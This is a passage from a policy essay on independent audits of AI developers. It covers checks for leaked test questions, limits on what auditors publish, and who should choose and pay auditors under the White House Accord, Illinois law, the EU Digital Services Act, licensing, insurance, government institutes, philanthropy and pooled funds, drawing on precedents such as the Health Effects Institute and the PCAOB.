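The simplest protection is a contract that forbids the developer from storing the auditor's questions or using them for training. A stronger option is to run the model in a secure enclave, the protected area of a chip described earlier. The auditor would encrypt its questions so only the program inside the enclave could read them. Alternatively, the developer could give the model to a trusted third party, and the auditor would send its questions there.

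The auditor can also check whether its questions have leaked, much as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Suppose it writes 800 questions and uses a random half in its first audit. A year later it asks a new model all 800, and the model fails on 10 per cent of the used questions and 20 per cent of the unused ones. Chance would usually produce a gap of at most about 5 percentage points, so the auditor would have good reason to believe the developer had trained on the used questions, perhaps by accident. It should then rely on the 20 per cent figure.

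### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors publish, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see much more than the public does and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

To protect trade secrets, the auditor could see everything it needs but publish a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. If a company would show a secret to a potential buyer, it can't easily argue that the secret is too valuable to show an auditor.

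Security is a stronger objection to having many auditors, because each one is another target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer could reasonably demand similar precautions and an outside test of the auditor's security. These measures would be expensive for a small group, so the developer or a funder might have to help pay.

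Users' privacy deserves more weight than either, because the people in the logs have not agreed to the audit. Many will have told a chatbot things they would not tell a friend. Data rooms and summaries protect them fairly well, although removing a name doesn't always make a long personal conversation anonymous. An auditor that needs to read whole conversations could ask those users for permission, though those who agree may not be typical.

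Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to keep all these limits narrow. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor's verdict depends heavily on judgement. An accountant can certify a company's cash without publishing its bank statements because other accountants agree on how to count cash. Readers must place much more trust in an AI auditor who concludes that the risk is low but can't show why.

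Some redactions could also expire. Anthropic's concern that METR's evidence might speed up competitors will matter less once they have made the same discoveries, which may take only a year or two. The agreement could require the developer to review each redaction every year and either release the material or explain to the auditor why it should stay secret. The developer would then release a training method that everyone already used, but could still withhold instructions for making a weapon.

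## Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that AI developers should pay for audits through a common fund and that someone else should choose the auditors. No current law or agreement for AI developers works that way. Under the White House Accord, and under an Illinois law that requires audits from 2028, each developer picks its own auditor and pays it directly. Other proposals would give the choice to insurers, governments or donors, who have interests of their own.

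The table below compares the options on who selects the auditor, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who checks its work.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody routinely; the state receives a redacted report |
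| EU platform audits | Platform | Platform | Platform | European Commission, which receives the full report |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer | Licensing agency |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer, which loses money if the audit is wrong |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Legislature and public spending watchdogs |
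| Philanthropy | Donors, by choosing whom to support | Donors | Donors, by ending support | Other researchers, if they can get the data |
| Pooled fund with assigned auditors | Fund | All developers, by a formula | Fund | Fund, through back-checks |

### Direct hiring under the White House Accord

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the Accord requires each company to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control is operating as intended.

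The deadlines make this worse. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so they may sign audit contracts a month before settling what the auditor will test. According to Stan, they also promised to announce a plan for the controls by the end of December, which should give the auditor something to work from. The board committees have no firm deadline. The Jerusalem Post quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January.

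The best argument for the Accord is speed. An imperfect audit in early 2027 could find problems that an Illinois audit would not look for until 2028. The signatories also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's report, or to tell anyone if it dismisses the auditor.

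The companies could fix part of this themselves by letting the board committee hire the auditor. Since 2002, American law has made independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing a listed company's financial auditor. Under the Accord, the committee oversees the AI auditor and receives its reports, but it isn't required to hire the auditor. Giving it that job would keep the choice inside the company but take it away from the managers whose controls are being tested.

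The two commercial auditors who have publicly called for stricter rules have a stake in those rules. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of audit quality. These ideas are sensible, and Desai gives a good example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. But they would still let developers choose their auditors, which suits a firm that is good at winning clients.

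### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's law applies to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making any payment depend on the audit's result. It also requires the auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same rules in the final law.

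These rules would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still owns part of it, but they would not stop OpenAI, because Anthropic's stake would not give OpenAI and Goodfire an interest in each other. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also does not limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client, or protect an auditor whose client drops it after a bad report.

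The audit's scope is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose chatbot encourages delusions in thousands of users.

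The law is stronger on access. Auditors are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But developers may restrict copying and note-taking, which would make it hard for a second team to check the audit. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from trusting companies' own reports to having outsiders verify them. Outside verification is the law's main attraction, and no other American state requires it. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such audits, also warns that audit reports could become evidence in lawsuits. It tells developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Developers will therefore have a strong reason to care how the auditor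 words its findings.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit before the requirement begins. A trial could help a developer fix real problems early, but it could also let the developer try several auditors in private and hire the most lenient one for the official audit, much as some developers did with their models on Chatbot Arena.

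Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Traditional audit firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. A shortage might make auditors bolder because they could easily find other work, but if AI developers are nearly the only customers, an auditor that loses one has few alternatives.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. These sums are small for companies of this size and may be less than a very thorough audit would cost. A developer that considered only the penalties might skip the audit, although the bad publicity would probably cost it more.

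### Platform audits in the European Union

Europe has more experience with compulsory technology audits. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

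The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It must not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and must not hamper or unduly influence the auditor's work.

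If an auditor can keep a client for ten years, being too strict in the first year could lose it nine more years of fees. Even Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

Europe adds a regulator that can act on the findings. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The Commission receives the report without the redactions made for the public, can conduct its own investigation of the platform, and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

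The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms. They included negative findings, so auditors were willing to criticise the platforms that had chosen and paid them. But some auditors declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among the duties outsiders most wanted to know about. A favourable conclusion would embarrass the auditor if the Commission then fined the platform, and an unfavourable one could damage the platform's defence. Nobody has systematically repeated the auditors' tests, so the number of problems they missed is unknown.

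### Licensed verifiers

Several American bills would have governments license private organisations, called independent verification organisations, to audit AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says a federal official, the Under Secretary, would license and oversee the verifiers. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, verifiers would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and Congress's Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough of them.

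Connecticut has enacted a pilot. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and that a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely. A similar bill in California failed this year.

Supporters argue that governments understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say verifiers could work out good standards and update them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that FRONTIER Act verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. That is more demanding than the auditor's task in Illinois, which is mostly to check that the developer complied with the law and its own plan. Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the model legislation, wants verifiers to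 compete in a market.

LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. Competition would then reward verifiers for pleasing developers, as it seems to have rewarded rating agencies for pleasing bond issuers when Fitch entered the market. Giving the certificate legal value strengthens that incentive, because a developer would pay more for one that might save it millions in court.

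The government can take away a verifier's licence, and that loss could be a very large penalty, P, in the inequality L > c × P. But with only five verifiers in Connecticut, the state might hesitate to shut one down and leave companies without one to hire. Regulators could keep the licensing system and remove most of LawAI's objection by assigning a licensed verifier to each developer. This would be a small change to the bills, but it would end competition for customers among verifiers, which is a large part of the scheme's appeal to its supporters.

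### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would require AI developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepts a careless audit may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate one. The developer would still pay for the audit through its premium, but the insurer would choose the auditor. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

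Insurers have inspected technology for safety before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations, which now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

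Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but AI catastrophes may be too rare for that. Suppose six developers each carry $10 billion of cover, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that uses all of it. The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year for each developer. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $1 million. The chance of no disaster in 30 years would be about 84 per cent at the higher risk (0.999¹⁸⁰) and 98 per cent at the lower. The insurer probably could not tell from three decades of claims data which premium was right.

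The insurer would also lose no more than the policy limit. If a disaster caused $200 billion of harm, a $10 billion policy would cover a twentieth of it, and the insurer would have little financial reason to care about the rest. American nuclear power has a similar problem. The law requires plants to carry private insurance and makes their owners share the cost of larger accidents, but it caps the industry's total liability.

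Insurance would probably work better for common, moderate harms, such as a customer service agent making unauthorised refunds. Insurers can learn from these quickly, and courts can assess damages for them. Insurers would have much less reason to look for harms that rarely lead to successful claims, including many of the harms in private conversations that worry chatbot auditors. They would also have no obvious reason to publish what they find, so a compulsory insurance law would need to require public reports.

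### Government institutes

A government institute takes no fees from developers and does not need them to renew its contract. It can also hold secrets that a developer would not share with a small nonprofit, such as classified information about biological weapons. This may be the strongest argument for having public auditors assess the most dangerous capabilities.

But ministers can change what the institute looks for. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government may have had good reasons to concentrate on security, but the harms that Britain's best-funded AI auditor studies could now change with an election.

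The American institute also has a mandate that could conflict with strict testing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it both to evaluate AI systems and to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A damaging report on an American model could give foreign regulators an argument for acting. There is no good evidence that this has softened the centre's findings, but ideally an auditor would not have both jobs.

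State governments also face federal pressure. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. An agency that depends on federal goodwill for other programmes might hesitate to enforce the law.

### Philanthropy

Donations can pay for audits that no company would commission, and an auditor funded this way can publish without worrying about its next fee. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's fundraising suggests that donors can support at least one large auditor very well, but METR is not typical of evaluators.

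Some donors also have ties to the developers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has been one of the main donors to AI safety nonprofits. Such a donor may sincerely want tough audits but still own shares that would lose value after a tough audit. Rules that bar auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit don't cover the auditors' donors. Auditors could adopt METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees and extend it to gifts from developers' major investors, but they would lose some of the people most willing to fund them.

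Donors also influence which questions auditors study. People who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe may have little interest in whether a chatbot gives voters the right deadline. The auditors they fund could be honest about everything they test and still not test for ordinary product failures.

### How car makers and the US government share research costs

The Health Effects Institute is an American nonprofit that has funded research on air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically pays half of its core budget and the motor vehicle industry pays the other half. The companies divide their half roughly according to how many vehicles or engines they sell in the United States. If the core budget were $10 million, a company with 15 per cent of sales would pay about $750,000, or 7.5 per cent of the total.

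An independent board governs the institute. A committee of scientists, not the sponsors, selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its sponsors. The two groups of sponsors also tend to want different answers, since an agency that regulates exhaust fumes may welcome evidence of harm that car makers would rather not see.

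The institute's best-known work went against the industry's interests. In the 1990s companies and politicians challenged two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Harvard University and the American Cancer Society gave the institute access to their data, and a new team reanalysed it and largely confirmed the original findings in 2000.

The institute has also published results that engine makers liked. In 2015 it reported that breathing exhaust from newer diesel engines for up to 30 months did not cause lung tumours in rats. That finding may well be right, and one favourable study is not a sign of bias. But nobody seems to have compared the institute's studies with others on the same questions to test whether its funding arrangement works.

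A German research group shows what can happen without the government's half of the funding. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler funded the group, which in 2014 commissioned an experiment in which monkeys breathed diesel exhaust. Volkswagen supplied a car with software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests. The New Mexico laboratory that ran the experiment had also done the institute's rat study, so the laboratory's quality was not the only thing that mattered.

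The arrangement is also vulnerable because half the money comes from the government. If one car maker left, the Health Effects Institute would lose a small part of its budget, but if the EPA stopped paying, it would lose half and become an industry-funded body. The institute also differs from an auditor in that it mostly studies pollutants, not individual companies' products, so a car maker can't fail one of its studies the way a chatbot can fail an audit.

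### How listed companies pay for the audit regulator

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on those companies. Each company's share depends on its stock market value:

company's fee = total levy on companies × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay)

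If the total levy were $300 million, a company that made up 2 per cent of the market would pay $6 million. Smaller companies are exempt, and stockbrokers pay a separate share. If a company refuses to pay, the board's rules normally forbid its auditor to sign a clean audit opinion. Nobody can reduce the levy by complaining about a strict inspection, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's budget each year.

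The levy pays only for checking auditors. Listed companies still choose and pay their own audit firms, so the board changed only the last column of the table above. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which counts as a serious deficiency, in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better.

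Some evidence suggests that inspections help. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the US audit regulator could inspect with firms in countries that barred its inspectors. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive.

Secure funding did not prevent a serious scandal. In 2015 an employee left the board for the accounting firm KPMG and took confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others later leaked more, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm used the information to improve its files before inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Back-checks on AI auditors could have the same problem, since they work only if the auditor doesn't know which findings someone will check.

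The levy has not protected the board from politics either. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and the next chair left in 2025 after the SEC asked for her resignation. That year, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. A levy is harder to cut than an annual grant, but the government can still replace the people who spend the money.

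### A pooled fund for AI audits

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That comes to about $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they considered, $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long.

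Even the lowest of these contributions could pay for a very thorough annual audit, with money left for back-checks. The lack of qualified people would be a bigger constraint. If a fund had only six suitable teams and two had recently worked for the developer being audited, it would have four to choose from, and perhaps none would know that type of product. Italy's experience suggests that a purely random draw could make this worse. The fund could instead draw at random from the teams that are competent and free of conflicts, and spend part of its money on training more teams.

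Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, to bring the companies together and provide the first funding. The proposal's weakness is that it starts as a voluntary scheme, so a developer could stop contributing after a bad audit. With six equal contributors, one departure would remove almost 17 per cent of the budget. If a government paid half, as the EPA does for the Health Effects Institute, one departure would remove about 8 per cent.

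A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would be safer, and it would be more reliable if it were based on spending or computing power rather than profit. The European Commission charges the largest platforms a supervision fee capped at 0.05 per cent of each company's annual profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Under a similar cap, AI developers could pay nothing for years, because they can lose money while their products spread.

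Illinois's new law requires the largest AI developers to share the state's costs of administering it, but they will still hire their own auditors. A later law could use a similar charge to pay auditors assigned by the state or an independent fund. Developers would probably resist losing the right to choose their auditors, as Italy's large towns did.

### Which options secure access?

Changing who pays an auditor does not by itself give the auditor access to the developer's records. Auditors funded by philanthropy still depend on developers for access, and so would auditors paid from a voluntary pooled fund, because a developer could contribute to the fund and still refuse to share its logs. Government institutes have the same problem where developers take part in their tests voluntarily. Under the Accord, the developer chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor sees.

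Article 37 and the Illinois law do better on access than on selection, because they require companies to provide what the auditor needs. The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's scheme could do the same if verifiers can refuse to certify a developer that withholds records. Compulsory insurance would give insurers similar leverage, since a developer would have to satisfy at least one of them to operate legally.

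Independent funding is not enough, as the PCAOB's experience in China shows. For more than a decade, China kept the board's inspectors from fully examining audit firms there, even though the levy funded inspections. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if inspectors stayed shut out. Two years later, the board reported that it had full access for the first time.
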